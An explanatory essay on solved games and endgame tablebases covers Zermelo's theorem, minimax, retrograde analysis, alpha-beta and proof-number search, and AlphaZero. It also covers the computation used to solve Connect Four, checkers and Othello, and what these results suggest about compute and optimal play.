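# What solved games and endgame tablebases show about computation and optimal play

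## Perfect play, and the argument drawn from games

Connect Four, checkers and Othello are solved games: researchers have worked out by computer how each one ends if neither player makes a mistake. Chess is solved only for positions with few pieces left, and full-size Go is unsolved, though programs play both better than any human. Where a solution exists, anyone can check a strong program's moves against it and count the mistakes. In most skilled work, we can tell that one performer is better than another, but not how far the better one falls short of the best possible. These games therefore offer unusual evidence of how much extra computation improves play, which is useful in arguments about how capable AI systems will become.

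### Why a best way to play exists

In chess, checkers and Go, two players with opposed interests move in turn, both see the whole board, nothing depends on chance, and the number of possible positions is finite. In any such game, every position has a game-theoretic value, which is the result (win, draw or loss) when both sides play perfectly. Perfect play means choosing, in every position, a move that keeps the best result the player can force.

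These two definitions look circular, since each mentions the other. The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo addressed the problem in a 1913 paper, which Schwalbe and Walker translated into English in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (1997). He wanted to define the value of a chess position without psychological notions such as a "perfect player". He considered every way the game could continue from a given position. If some set of these continuations lets White win whatever Black replies, White has a forced win. If no such set exists, but another lets White avoid defeat forever whatever Black replies, White can force at least a draw, since Zermelo counted an endless game as a draw. If neither set exists, Black can force a win. So in chess either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw. Textbooks now call this Zermelo's theorem.

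Schwalbe and Walker show that Zermelo did not prove the three-way theorem by reasoning backwards from the end of the game, as textbooks often say, and that he was more interested in how long a forced win can take. He claimed that it never takes more moves than the game has positions, because a longer win would pass through some position twice, and White could have made his second move from that position the first time. Dénes König found a gap in this argument, because Black may not answer the same way both times. László Kalmár closed the gap in a paper of 1928/29, which also gives a clear general statement of the theorem.

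The argument applies beyond chess. It works for checkers without changes, and it fits Go even more neatly, because *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) uses rules that forbid any move that repeats an earlier position, so every game must end.

The theorem leaves open which of the three cases holds for chess. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950) wrote that the result is in practice an existence theorem, since nobody has a practical method for sorting positions into the three classes. He added a variant in which one can prove something about the value of the game without knowing which moves to play. If players may pass, White can always get at least a draw. If he has a winning first move, he plays it, and if he has none, he passes, which leaves Black with the mirror image of a position that has no winning move.

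### Five counters

Minimax is the rule for computing the value of a position. A finished game has value +1 if the first player has won, 0 if it is a draw and −1 if the second player has won. A position with the first player to move takes the highest value among the positions that player can reach in one move, and a position with the second player to move takes the lowest. Working backwards from the finished positions gives every position its value.

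A small take-away game can be solved by hand. Five counters lie on the table, players take turns removing one or two, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Both players have the same moves available, so each position only needs to be classified as won or lost for the player about to move. A position is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost otherwise.

| Counters left | Counters after the move | Result for the player about to move | Move that secures it |
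|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | loss: the opponent took the last one | none |
| 1 | 0 | win | take one |
| 2 | 1 or 0 | win | take two |
| 3 | 2 or 1 | loss | none |
| 4 | 3 or 2 | win | take one |
| 5 | 4 or 3 | win | take two |

The first player wins by taking two counters. Taking one instead leaves four, and the opponent then wins by taking one. A move like this, which worsens the game-theoretic value for the player who makes it, is called an outcome-changing error.

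The table also shows a pattern in which the player about to move is in a losing position exactly when the number of counters is a multiple of three. Someone who notices this can play perfectly with a million counters without searching. Shannon mentions a similar formula for Nim and a machine, already built by 1950, that used it to play without error. He knew of no simple exact formula for chess and thought there probably never would be one, because the rules are too arbitrary and complicated.

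### Positions and games

The five-counter game has six positions, from five counters down to none, but eight possible games, since eight different sequences of ones and twos add up to five. With fifty counters there are 51 positions and just over 20 billion games. Many games pass through the same position, and its value only has to be worked out once, so the fifty-counter game can be solved by filling in a table of 51 lines instead of tracing every game separately.

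Popular accounts of chess tend to quote the number of possible games, which is much larger than the number of positions. Shannon estimated it at 10^120, assuming a game of 40 moves by each side and about 30 legal moves in a typical position, or roughly a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves. A machine that examined one such game every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Shannon estimated the number of positions at about 10^43, but his formula counted only boards with all 32 pieces present and ignored pawn promotion. *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams* (2021) reports that Chinchalkar proved in 1996 that the true figure cannot exceed about 1.78 × 10^46. For the best current estimate, the computer scientist John Tromp constructed a set of 8.7 × 10^45 positions that must include every legal one, drew two million at random, and had each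 one checked for whether real play could reach it. A little over 5% passed, which gives about 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions, with a sampling error below 1% (Tromp, *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*, 2025).

The gap between the number of positions and the number of games is wider in Go. Tromp and Farnebäck count 57 legal positions and 386,356,909,593 possible games on a 2 × 2 board. The standard 19 × 19 board has about 2.08 × 10^170 legal positions. They know all 171 digits of the exact number from a calculation that took more than 250,000 processor-hours. *John Tromp and the Big Numbers of Go* (American Go E-Journal, 2016) reports that the number of possible games on that board is more than a googolplex (a one followed by 10^100 zeros).

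So the number of possible games greatly overstates the work needed to solve a game. The number of positions is the better guide, but for chess even that is very large. Shannon also considered a "dictionary" with one entry per position and dismissed it as unfeasible.

### How programs play without a solution

A heuristic program estimates the value of positions instead of proving it. Shannon's sample formula gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, takes off half a point for each weak pawn, and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. The program does a tree search, looking ahead through possible moves and replies as far as the available computation allows. It applies the formula to the positions it reaches and carries the scores back by minimax as if they were true values. In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies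 to each. Black's best replies hold White to +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. The arithmetic is the same as with the counters, but the values at the end of the search are now estimates, and a wrong estimate can lead the program to choose a wrong move.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind built in 2017 for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), replaced the hand-written formula with a neural network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and a single number that estimates the game's result. The first output on its own amounts to a policy network, which proposes moves from the position without looking ahead.

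The search then uses both to run a series of simulated continuations from the current position. At each step it favours moves that the network rates as probable, that have led to good estimates so far, and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. It averages the estimates along each branch, whereas minimax would take the maximum or minimum, so the network's errors tend to cancel out. In a match, the program plays the move that its simulations visited most often.

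Training uses the same search. The network starts out random, and the program plays against itself, running 800 simulations for each move. Training then adjusts the network so that its estimate of the result moves towards how the game ended, and its move probabilities move towards the search's choices. The next search starts from the adjusted network's guesses, which reflect what earlier searches worked out. The designers supplied only the rules and a few settings based on them. The rules are important because the program uses them to generate every position in its simulations and to score the finished games.

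AlphaZero searches selectively. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, the leading conventional program of the time, examined 70 million. At a minute per move, AlphaZero would examine roughly five million of the approximately 10^44 possible chess positions.

### Measuring strength and counting compute

Strength in these games usually appears as an Elo rating, a scale on which a difference in points predicts the expected score between two players. A win counts 1 and a draw ½. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, the expected score of A per game, in the form that the international chess federation uses in FIDE's *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), is

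E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, which is a score of 64 points out of 100. A lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 0.64, so on this result AlphaZero stood about 100 points above Stockfish. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or an expected score of about 0.91.

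The Elo formula is a model, and real results can drift from its predictions. FIDE found that they had, and compressed its rating list in March 2024 to bring the two back into line. More important here, the formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every player's rating would change no prediction. The scale therefore compares players with one another and does not show how close any of them is to perfect play. Frequent draws also compress the scale, as Silver and colleagues note of top-level chess, so the same number of points may not represent the same improvement in two different games.

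Compute, the amount of calculation a program uses, comes in two kinds. Training compute goes into making the program. AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours and 44 million games of self-play, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the games and another 64 training the networks. Compute per move is what the finished program uses to choose each move. In its match against Stockfish, AlphaZero ran on one machine with four such chips and had one minute per move. Each kind of compute can partly replace the other, since a better-trained network needs less search to find the same move. The developer pays for training once, while whoever runs the program pays for the compute used on every move.

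### The argument and its opposite

A maximiser picks the best option by its own measure. A satisficer, the economist Herbert Simon's term, stops at an option it considers good enough. Shannon had something like satisficing in mind when he remarked that people might be satisfied with a machine that designed good electrical filters, even if the filters were not always the best possible.

The argument under test draws a conclusion about open environments from games. An open environment, such as a business or a research project, has no complete, fixed list of states, moves and results. The argument runs as follows.

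1. In games with fixed rules, added compute has brought play close to the optimum.
2. It did so at a rate that can be projected.
3. Open environments resemble these games in the respects that matter.

Conclusion: cheaper compute will bring AI systems close to optimal behaviour in open environments too.

If this is right, settling for a good enough choice may be temporary. A system that stops searching early to save computation would search further as computing power grew, and its choices would eventually be hard to tell from a maximiser's.

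"Close" in the first premise has to be defined by a measure. The optimality gap is how far actual play falls short of perfect play on a stated measure, such as the share of moves that are outcome-changing errors or the points dropped against a perfect opponent. A program can have a small gap on one measure and a large one on another. The second premise holds only if each doubling of compute removes a fairly steady, or at least predictable, part of the gap. Only the third premise is about the world outside games.

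The opposite argument starts from the same record. Only small games, and the small endings of larger ones, have been solved. The number of positions grows far faster than the board. Go has 57 positions on a two by two board, 12,675 on three by three, about 414 billion on five by five, and the 171-digit number on the full board. No increase in computing speed keeps up with that growth. Open environments are larger than any board game, if it makes sense to count their states at all, so their optimum stays out of reach however cheap compute becomes.

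The two arguments conflict less directly than they seem to, because the first is about how well programs play and the second is about what people have proved. A program could in principle play perfect chess without anyone being able to confirm it.

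## What counts as solving a game, and how it is done

### Three levels of solution

Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished three levels of solving a game, each of which includes the one before, and researchers still use his terms. An ultra-weak solution establishes only the game-theoretic value of the starting position, which is the result if both sides play perfectly. A weak solution adds a strategy for each player that secures at least that value from the start, whatever the opponent does. A strong solution provides strategies that do the same from every legal position, securing at least the value of that position.

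Hex has an ultra-weak solution. Players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. One of them always succeeds, so there are no draws. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could put a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy, because an extra stone never hurts a player in Hex. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the first player must have a winning strategy. Like Shannon's argument about passing in chess, this proof doesn't show which moves to play. Müller (2023), in *Solution Methods for Two Player Games*, credits it to John Nash in 1952. The proof holds on boards of any size, whereas computers have found winning strategies only up to ten by ten, according to Müller.

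Checkers has a weak solution, which shows that either side can secure a draw from the starting position. Awari, a game in which players move 48 stones around a ring of pits, has a strong solution. Müller reports that in 2002 John Romein and Henri Bal computed the value and a best move for each of the 889,063,398,406 reachable positions, and that awari is also a draw.

Allis also required the strategy at the two higher levels to run on reasonable resources, by which he meant a state-of-the-art computer and several minutes per move. Without this condition, chess would already count as weakly solved, because a short program that searches the entire game tree is a complete strategy. That program could not choose its first move in any practical amount of time.

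### When the opponent makes a mistake

A weak solution does not have to give the losing side a way to exploit its opponent's mistakes. In the game with five counters, the first player can force a win, so the second player's value is a loss, and any moves achieve at least that. If the first player blunders and leaves four counters, a weak solution does not have to include the second player's winning reply. Allis noted more generally that when one side has a forced win, a program with a weak solution may show no skill when it plays the other side.

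Checkers is a harder case, because the proof must show that each side can get at least a draw. For each side, it needs one adequate move at each of that side's turns and an answer to every possible reply. If a reply is a losing mistake, the proof only has to show that the other side still has at least a draw, so it may not show that the position is now won or how to win it.

This gap appears within the first three moves. The proof rests on 19 three-move openings. Seven of them are exact draws, and one is a loss for Black, who moves first in checkers. For the other eleven, the computation established only that Black cannot win. The proof didn't need to settle whether White could win them, because Black has a different first move that draws. In practice the checkers program can be expected to exploit many mistakes, though the proof does not guarantee this. The program has exact values for every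 position with ten or fewer pieces, and its heuristic play before that point is very strong.

Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, proposed an intermediate level to close this gap. A semi-strong solution covers every position that can arise when either player always makes a best move and the other plays anything. It gives the exact value of each such position, and a best move wherever the perfect player is to move. In the game with five counters, it would have to include the position with four counters and the winning reply to it. It leaves out positions that arise only if both players make mistakes, or at least depart from the best moves that the solution selects.

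Those omitted positions make up most of a large game. Takizawa computed a semi-strong solution for 6 × 6 Othello, but when he tried to list every reachable position, he ran out of storage after more than four trillion. For Connect Four, he found that a semi-strong solution needs roughly nine thousand times fewer positions than a strong one. He used already known position values to pick out the ones required, so the comparison measures the size of the solution, not the work needed to find it.

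### Working backwards from checkmate

Retrograde analysis is the standard way to produce a strong solution. The ending of king and rook against king is a small enough example to follow. White, who has the rook, tries to checkmate. Black can at best draw, by capturing the rook or by stalemate, where Black has no legal move but is not in check. A program solves the ending as follows.

1. It lists every legal arrangement of the three pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. There are no pawns, so turning or reflecting the board changes nothing, and one of the kings only needs to stand on ten of the 64 squares.
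2. It marks every checkmate as lost for Black in zero moves. It sets stalemates aside as draws, along with positions where Black can take the rook, because two bare kings always draw.
3. It takes back one White move from each checkmate and marks the resulting positions as won for White in one move.
4. It takes back one Black move from each of those. It marks the resulting position as lost for Black only if every legal move Black has there leads to a position already marked as won for White.
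5. It repeats steps 3 and 4, raising the count each time, until a complete pass marks nothing new.
6. It records every unmarked position as a draw.

Suppose Black's king is in the corner on a8, White's king is on b6 and White's rook is on c8. This is checkmate, since the rook attacks along the back row and White's king guards the other two squares beside the corner. The rook could have come from any square from c1 to c7, so taking back its move gives seven positions that White wins in one move.

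From the position with the rook on c1, the program next takes back a Black move. The king can only have come from b8, because the other squares next to a8 are also next to White's king. With the king on b8 and Black to move, the rook guards c8 and White's king guards the three squares below, so Black has to move to a8 and the program marks the position as lost. If the rook were on h1 instead, Black could also go to c8, where White has no immediate checkmate, so the program leaves that position unmarked until a later pass.

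Steps 3 and 4 differ because, under the minimax rule, White needs only one good move, while Black is lost only when every move fails. The same rule explains why the unmarked positions are draws. If Black is to move in one of them, at least one move leads to a position not marked as a win for White. If White is to move, no move reaches a position marked as lost for Black. Black can therefore avoid the marked positions forever.

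The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Chess (King-Rook vs. King)* (1994) is a table of this kind, with 28,056 positions that are either drawn or won for White in zero to sixteen moves. Its description says that one repeated process generated all the entries, because computing each one separately would take far too much work. It doesn't guarantee that the table is correct, although the number of positions at each depth agrees with a table from 1977. Makers of larger tables check separately that each entry is consistent with those one move away.

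The program has to solve endings with fewer pieces first, because it uses their values to evaluate captures in larger endings. Romein and Bal solved awari in the same order, from one stone up to all 48.

### Alpha-beta search

Retrograde analysis has to store a value for every position, including those that no sensible game would reach. A weak solution needs values for far fewer positions, which forward search can find. The usual method is alpha-beta search, which gives the same answer as minimax but skips moves that cannot affect it.

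In Shannon's example, White has three moves, worth +1, −7 and −6, and Black has three replies to each. Plain minimax evaluates all nine final positions. Suppose the program checks all three replies to the first move and finds that the move is worth +1. It then turns to the second move and immediately finds the reply worth −7. That move can't be worth more than −7 to White, who already has +1, so the program skips the other two replies. It rejects the third move after one reply for the same reason, having evaluated five positions instead of nine.

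The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it starts with the move worth −7, continues with the one worth −6 and leaves the best move until last, each move is better than the ones before it, so the program can't skip any positions and evaluates all nine.

In general, let b be the number of moves in each position and d the number of moves the search looks ahead, counting each player's moves separately. The full tree has b^d final positions. To prove that a position is worth exactly v, a program needs to show two things:

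- White can get at least v. This takes one good move at each of White's turns and an answer to all b replies at each of Black's. The possibilities multiply only at every second move, which gives b^(d/2) final positions when d is even.
- Black can hold White to v. The same count applies with the roles exchanged.

The two sets share only the line of play in which both sides follow their own strategy, so the minimum is 2b^(d/2) − 1, which gives five when b is 3 and d is 2. With 30 moves per position and a search ten moves deep, the minimum is about 49 million final positions, compared with 590 trillion without pruning. A program with good move ordering can therefore look about twice as far ahead for the same work. The work still grows exponentially with depth, so search eventually becomes impossible even with alpha-beta.

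The two strategies in this count also make up a weak solution. For the search to be a proof, the program has to follow every line to a finished game or to a position whose exact value it already has. Heuristic estimates are still useful for choosing which move to try first, where a bad estimate wastes time but cannot make the result wrong.

Takizawa shows that, under the same ideal ordering, a semi-strong solution requires computation at most on the order of d × b^(d/2). The extra factor of d is there because, after the opponent departs from best play, the program has to find the best reply and its exact value, whereas for a weak solution it could stop at any reply that is good enough.

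### Proof-number search

A program that needs a proof can also choose what to examine next by estimating how much work is left. Proof-number search, which Allis developed with Maarten van der Meulen and Jaap van den Herik, works this way. It answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether White can force a win, so a game with draws may need two searches, one for whether White can win and another for whether White can at least draw.

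Each position in the search tree gets two numbers. The proof number is the smallest number of unexamined positions that would have to be wins for White to prove that White wins from that position. The disproof number is the smallest number that would have to not be wins for White to prove that White does not win from it.

Suppose White has two moves, B and C. Black has three replies to B, all unexamined. Black has two replies to C, and the program has already proved that White wins after one of them.

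| Position | Player to move | Proof number | Disproof number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unexamined reply | White | 1 | 1 |
| The reply already proved | White | 0 | infinite |
| After B | Black | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | lowest of 1, 1 and 1 = 1 |
| After C | Black | 0 + 1 = 1 | lowest of infinite and 1 = 1 |
| Start | White | lowest of 3 and 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

When Black is to move, White must win against every reply, so the program adds the replies' proof numbers. One reply that stops White is enough for a disproof, so it takes the lowest disproof number. When White is to move, one winning move is enough for a proof, so the program takes the lowest proof number and adds the disproof numbers. To choose which position to examine next, it starts at the top of the tree and follows the move with the lowest proof number on White's turns and the lowest disproof number on Black's. Here it reaches the unexamined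 reply to C.

If White wins there, C is a proven win and the program never needs to examine B. If White does not win there, C fails, and the numbers at the start become 3 and 1. If the position is still undecided and White has four continuations, its numbers become 1 and 4, and those at the start become 1 and 5. The program then keeps working on C, because one winning continuation would finish the proof.

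Allis showed that the program can always choose a position to examine that is useful both for proving the win and for disproving it. Any smallest set of positions that would prove the win shares at least one position with any smallest set that would disprove it. In the example, the shared position is the unexamined reply to C.

The method works best when some moves leave the opponent very few replies, as forced captures do in checkers. However, it keeps the whole tree in memory. Ayumu Nagai's later variant, df-pn, needs very little memory, and the checkers team used it alongside alpha-beta.

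Müller explains why strong play is much easier to achieve than proof. A playing program can concentrate on a few plausible moves for each side. A solver can do this only for the side whose result it is trying to prove, and it has to refute every move by the other side, including terrible ones. Neural networks like AlphaZero's help less with this, because they are slow to run and the proof contains a huge number of unlikely positions. Some researchers have instead trained a network to predict how large a proof will be, so that the search can try the smallest one first. They used it to solve some openings of a simplified form of Go on a 9 × 9 board.

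### What "optimal" means depends on the score

A table that records only win, draw or loss gives all winning moves the same value, so a program that relies on it can fail to win a won game. With king and rook against king, it could move the rook back and forth between safe squares, keeping a won position with every move, until the game was drawn by repetition.

Other tables record how far away the result is. Distance to mate is the number of moves until checkmate if the winner plays for the fastest checkmate and the loser for the slowest. The king-and-rook table uses this measure. Distance to zeroing is the number of moves until the winner can force a capture or a pawn move while keeping the win. The name comes from the fifty-move rule, under which a player may claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Either one resets the count to zero.

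The best move can differ between these measures. In one position with king and queen against king and rook, White can capture the rook immediately and give checkmate two moves later, or give check with the queen and checkmate on the next move.

| White's move | Result | Distance to mate | Distance to zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the rook | win | 3 | 1 |
| Give check | win | 2 | 2 (checkmate comes first) |

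A program that minimises distance to mate gives check, while one that minimises distance to zeroing takes the rook. A program with only the results could play either move.

Programmers disagree about whether a table of results alone solves a game. In the TalkChess forum thread *What exactly does "weakly" and "strongly" solved games mean*, klx (2021) had assumed that a search ending in such a table doesn't solve the game, because play might never finish. Another member convinced him that, at least in checkers, searching ahead from the table's positions makes enough progress. The programmer H. G. Muller denied that a table of results alone is a strong solution. Allis's definition supports Muller to some extent, since it requires a strategy that obtains the value, and a list of values doesn't always provide one.

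Rein Halbersma suggested calling a game "ultra-strongly solved" when the solution also gives the shortest wins. Muller replied that this amounts to an ordinary strong solution of a different game, in which a slower win counts as a worse result. This seems the clearest way to see it. Takizawa makes the same point about Othello, where scoring by win, draw or loss and scoring by disc difference define two different games, which may have different best moves. Even under one scoring system, several moves can be equally good, so his method needs an arbitrary rule for choosing among them.

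### Opponents who are not perfect

Minimax evaluates each move as if the opponent will find the best reply. Against someone who makes mistakes, a move that is perfect by this standard may not get the best result.

Tic-tac-toe is a draw after any first move, so even a strong solution rates all nine squares as equal. But if the first player takes a corner, the centre is the only one of the eight replies that avoids a forced loss. If the first player takes the centre, four replies avoid it. Against an opponent who replies at random, opening in a corner therefore leads to a winning position seven times in eight, and opening in the centre four times in eight. A strong solution shows how to win from any of those positions, but it gives no reason to prefer the corner.

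To choose the corner for this reason, a player needs a model of the opponent. If p(r | m) is the probability that the opponent answers move m with reply r, and V(m, r) is the score that the player can secure afterwards, the best move is the one that maximises

Σ_r p(r | m) × V(m, r).

A strong solution supplies every V but none of the probabilities, because they depend on the opponent and not on the rules. Distance to mate is only a rough substitute for them. A losing player can use it to find the longest defence, but that defence may be easy for a human to break down, and a shorter one may contain a difficult trap.

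The move with the highest expected score against a given opponent can even be an error that changes the game's outcome under perfect play. Suppose one move leads to a certain draw, worth half a point. Another loses to a single reply, which this opponent finds one time in ten, and wins against every other reply. The risky move is worth 0.9 points on average, yet anyone checking the game against a tablebase would count it as a mistake.

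## What it cost to solve Connect Four, checkers and Othello

Researchers solved Connect Four in 1988, checkers in 2007 and Othello in 2023. Much faster computers explain only part of this progress. Better methods also reduced the computation needed, and the rules of checkers make it easier to solve than its size suggests.

### Connect Four

In Connect Four, players take turns dropping discs into an upright board with seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four of their own discs wins. The game has 4,531,985,219,092 positions. According to Tromp's *John's Connect Four Playground*, James Allen announced a weak solution on 1 October 1988, and Victor Allis announced his own fifteen days later. Both found that the first player can force a win.

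Allen's program checked about six billion positions by brute force. Allis (1988), in *A Knowledge-based Approach of Connect-Four*, considered making a table of every position instead. His upper bound on the number of positions was 71 trillion, about 16 times the true number, and he calculated that the table would take at least four terabytes of storage, which was unrealistic at the time. He therefore wrote VICTOR, a program that applied nine strategic rules he had proved correct, so it did not need to search any position the rules could settle.

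A smaller board shows how a rule can replace search. Suppose the board has an even number of columns, each only two squares high, so a player can win only with four discs in a horizontal line. The second player pairs the columns (first with second, third with fourth, and so on) and answers every disc in one column with a disc in the other column of its pair. The first player then never gets both of a pair's squares in the same row. Any horizontal line of four covers both columns of at least one pair, so the first player can't win, however wide the board is.

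On the standard board, VICTOR's rules were enough to show that the first player can't force a win without starting in the centre column. The rules left too many positions undecided after a centre start, so Allis combined them with an early form of proof-number search. Proving that the first player wins from there took about 350 hours of processor time on two Sun-4 computers. The whole project used more than 1,000 hours, mostly because of hardware problems and Allis's choices about which moves to investigate. At one point he rejected a winning move that VICTOR had selected for the first player, and a long search showed that his preferred move gave the opponent at least a draw. Two expert players had also wrongly believed that the second player could at least draw from the opening position.

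Tromp later computed the value of every position with eight discs on the board, which took about 40,000 hours on workstations. With those values stored, a program can evaluate any position in the game within seconds. Böck (2025) produced the first table covering every position in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, using one core of a desktop processor and 128 GB of memory for 47 hours. The table is 89.6 GB, or about one byte for every 50 positions. It shows that one of the seven opening moves wins, two draw and four lose. If both sides play perfectly, the first player completes a line with the 41st of the 42 discs.

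Two of Böck's other results allow a comparison with the earlier work:

- An ordinary alpha-beta search, without the table and with only a few simple checks for threats, confirmed the first player's win in 128 seconds. Allis had needed 350 hours, or about 10,000 times as long.
- With help from the table, Böck's computer evaluated every position with eight discs in just over five hours on 16 cores. Including the 47 hours for the table, that is about 130 core-hours, compared with Tromp's 40,000.

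Faster machines account for much of this, but the programs also differ. For the complete table, Böck's paper gives a better idea of how much the method contributed. He used binary decision diagrams, which represent a set of positions as a network of yes-or-no questions about the board. Positions with features in common share parts of the network, so they don't need separate entries. Stefan Edelkamp and Peter Kissmann had earlier used these diagrams, with two questions for each square, to solve a 6 × 6 board in under 23 hours with 64 GB of memory. In 2014, they and a colleague estimated that a related method would take 93 days to solve the standard board on a machine with 192 GB.

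Böck's encoding needed only about one yes-or-no question per square. Because discs always fall as far as they can, the first "yes" down a column marks the lowest empty square, and each answer below it shows which player owns the disc there. This encoding let him solve the game with 128 GB of memory, which was not enough with the older encoding.

The computation required grows quickly with board size. Adding one row to the standard board gives 36 times as many positions, 162 trillion, and Böck's program took almost two days just to count them. In 2005, Tromp solved a board with nine columns and six rows by examining about 20 trillion positions over about 2,000 hours.

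### Checkers

Checkers starts with twelve pieces on each side. Ordinary pieces move diagonally forward, and those that reach the far side become kings, which can also move backward. A player who can capture must do so. The game has about 5 × 10^20 positions. Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta began work on it in 1989 and announced in 2007 that perfect play leads to a draw, as expert players had long expected.

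The team could not have solved the game by storing every position in a table, because the table would have needed about 10^18 bytes, or a million terabytes, even with excellent compression.

Search alone was also infeasible, even by the team's deliberately optimistic estimate. The estimate assumed a game of 70 moves, counting each player's moves separately, with 23 forced captures that leave no choice. If each of the other 47 moves offers eight options, the full tree has 8^47 final positions. Alpha-beta search with perfect move ordering would reduce this to about 8^(47/2), or roughly 10^21, which would still have taken more than a lifetime to search.

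The solution to checkers combined retrograde analysis with forward search. Retrograde analysis produced a database of the exact value of every position with ten or fewer pieces. The database covers 39 trillion positions in 237 GB, only about one in 13 million of the positions in the game. But play reaches it once 14 of the 24 pieces have been captured, and compulsory captures tend to remove pieces quickly. A search from the starting position can stop when it reaches a position in the database, so the forward search needed only about 10^14 positions, roughly ten million times fewer than the optimistic estimate for search alone.

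The figure of 10^14 is approximate. The stored proof tree contains about 10^7 positions, and each one represents a search of about 10^7 more. Storing every line down to the database would have taken many tens of terabytes, so the team kept only the top of the tree. When a game goes beyond it, the program repeats a search that takes about two minutes.

The rules also made the database easier to build. Captured pieces never return, ordinary pieces never move backward, and kings never turn back into ordinary pieces. This allowed Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues to divide the work into slices and solve them in order (*Building the Checkers 10-Piece Endgame Databases*, 2004). The part of the database with five pieces on each side has 630 slices, and the largest contains 171 billion positions. At two bits per position, that slice needed about 40 GB during the computation.

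The team saved more space by recording only wins, draws and losses, without distances. They also left out the values of positions where either side could capture. A program can recover these by playing out the captures and looking up the results, although this sometimes takes a lot of computation.

For the forward search, Schaeffer (2005) expected that the team would have to prove roughly 50 of the 174 three-move openings, but 19 were enough. One opening could have replaced seven others, but human analysts thought it was a win for the first player, and a preliminary computer analysis agreed. The team proved the seven instead, using fewer than 900,000 searches in total, while the most demanding single opening took 2.2 million.

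Across all 19 openings, the program ran about 15 million searches. Each one normally had 15 seconds for alpha-beta search and, if that failed, 100 seconds for proof-number search. If every search had used both allowances, the total would have been about 55 computer-years. This estimate seems about right because the team had an average of 50 computers running over the final year, though some searches ran much longer than planned. The smallest version of the proof used only 3.3 million of the searches, but the team could not have known in advance which ones would be unnecessary.

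### Can the checkers proof be trusted?

The proof is too large for a person to check line by line. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated most of the work of building the database to confirm that every stored value was consistent with the others. This verification took about 40% of the time needed to build the database. Other researchers independently verified some of the computations. The team also compared the main lines of the proof with published human analysis and found mistakes only in the human analysis.

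"Checkers Is Solved" argues that a remaining error would probably not change the result. If a position 40 moves from the start had the wrong value, that error would be extremely unlikely to pass through every earlier choice and alter the value of the whole game. This argument is convincing for isolated faults, such as a damaged file, but less so for a programming mistake that affects many positions in the same way.

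Draws by repetition could have caused a mistake of that kind. Whether a move repeats an earlier position depends on the moves that came before it, so a program that reuses a stored result can wrongly treat a position as a draw. The team developed an improved search algorithm to deal with this.

### Othello

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line, and the trapped discs change colour. The player with more discs at the end wins. The game has about 10^28 positions, or about 20 million times as many as checkers.

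Checkers gets simpler as pieces are captured, but Othello discs never leave the board. A full board has up to 2^64 possible colourings, or about 1.8 × 10^19, so a database built backward from the final positions would be enormous before it reached back even one move. The four-stage proof in *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) instead relied on forward search, most of it done by Edax, an existing Othello program.

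1. Takizawa listed every position with 50 empty squares, which means after ten moves. Treating rotations and reflections as the same position, and leaving out those where the player to move has no legal move, he found 2,958,551. Edax spent ten seconds estimating the value of each one, and longer if the position looked close to a draw.
2. He selected 2,587 of these positions and predicted a result for each. He chose them so that, if every prediction was correct, the starting position had to be a draw.
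3. For each of the 2,587, another program chose positions with 36 empty squares whose values would prove the prediction. It used estimates to keep the number small.
4. A modified version of Edax searched from those positions to the end of the game. When a result differed from its estimate, the selection program could ask for more positions, and the process continued until the proof was complete.

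All 2,587 predictions were correct. The proof required results for about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, and Edax searched roughly 1.5 × 10^18 positions to obtain them. Takizawa gives its speed as 12 million positions per second per gigahertz on each core, so the search would take a single 3 GHz core about 1,300 years. He used a supercomputer belonging to his employer, the Japanese company Preferred Networks.

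Much of this work went into positions where one player already seemed clearly ahead. Takizawa could not skip them because each one still needed a proof. Some were surprisingly slow to solve, possibly because Edax's estimates are less accurate for positions that rarely occur in real games.

Takizawa acknowledges that his result only just qualifies as a weak solution. His program looks up stored results until 36 empty squares remain, then relies on Edax to search to the end. An average position at that point would take a 3 GHz core about half a minute, but some borderline positions take far more computation. Takizawa argues that the program still meets the requirement to run on reasonable resources, since personal computers keep improving. He notes that storing more results would make it faster, but he left that out to announce the solution sooner.

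The computer scientist Lance Fortnow pointed out in *Othello. Solved* (November 2023) that nobody had yet independently verified or refereed the result. Takizawa had published his code and data, and most of the computers he used had error-correcting memory.

In the 1980s, Fortnow and a school friend wrote an Othello program that played perfectly from 14 moves before the end on an original IBM PC. About four decades later, Edax could do the same from 36 moves before the end.

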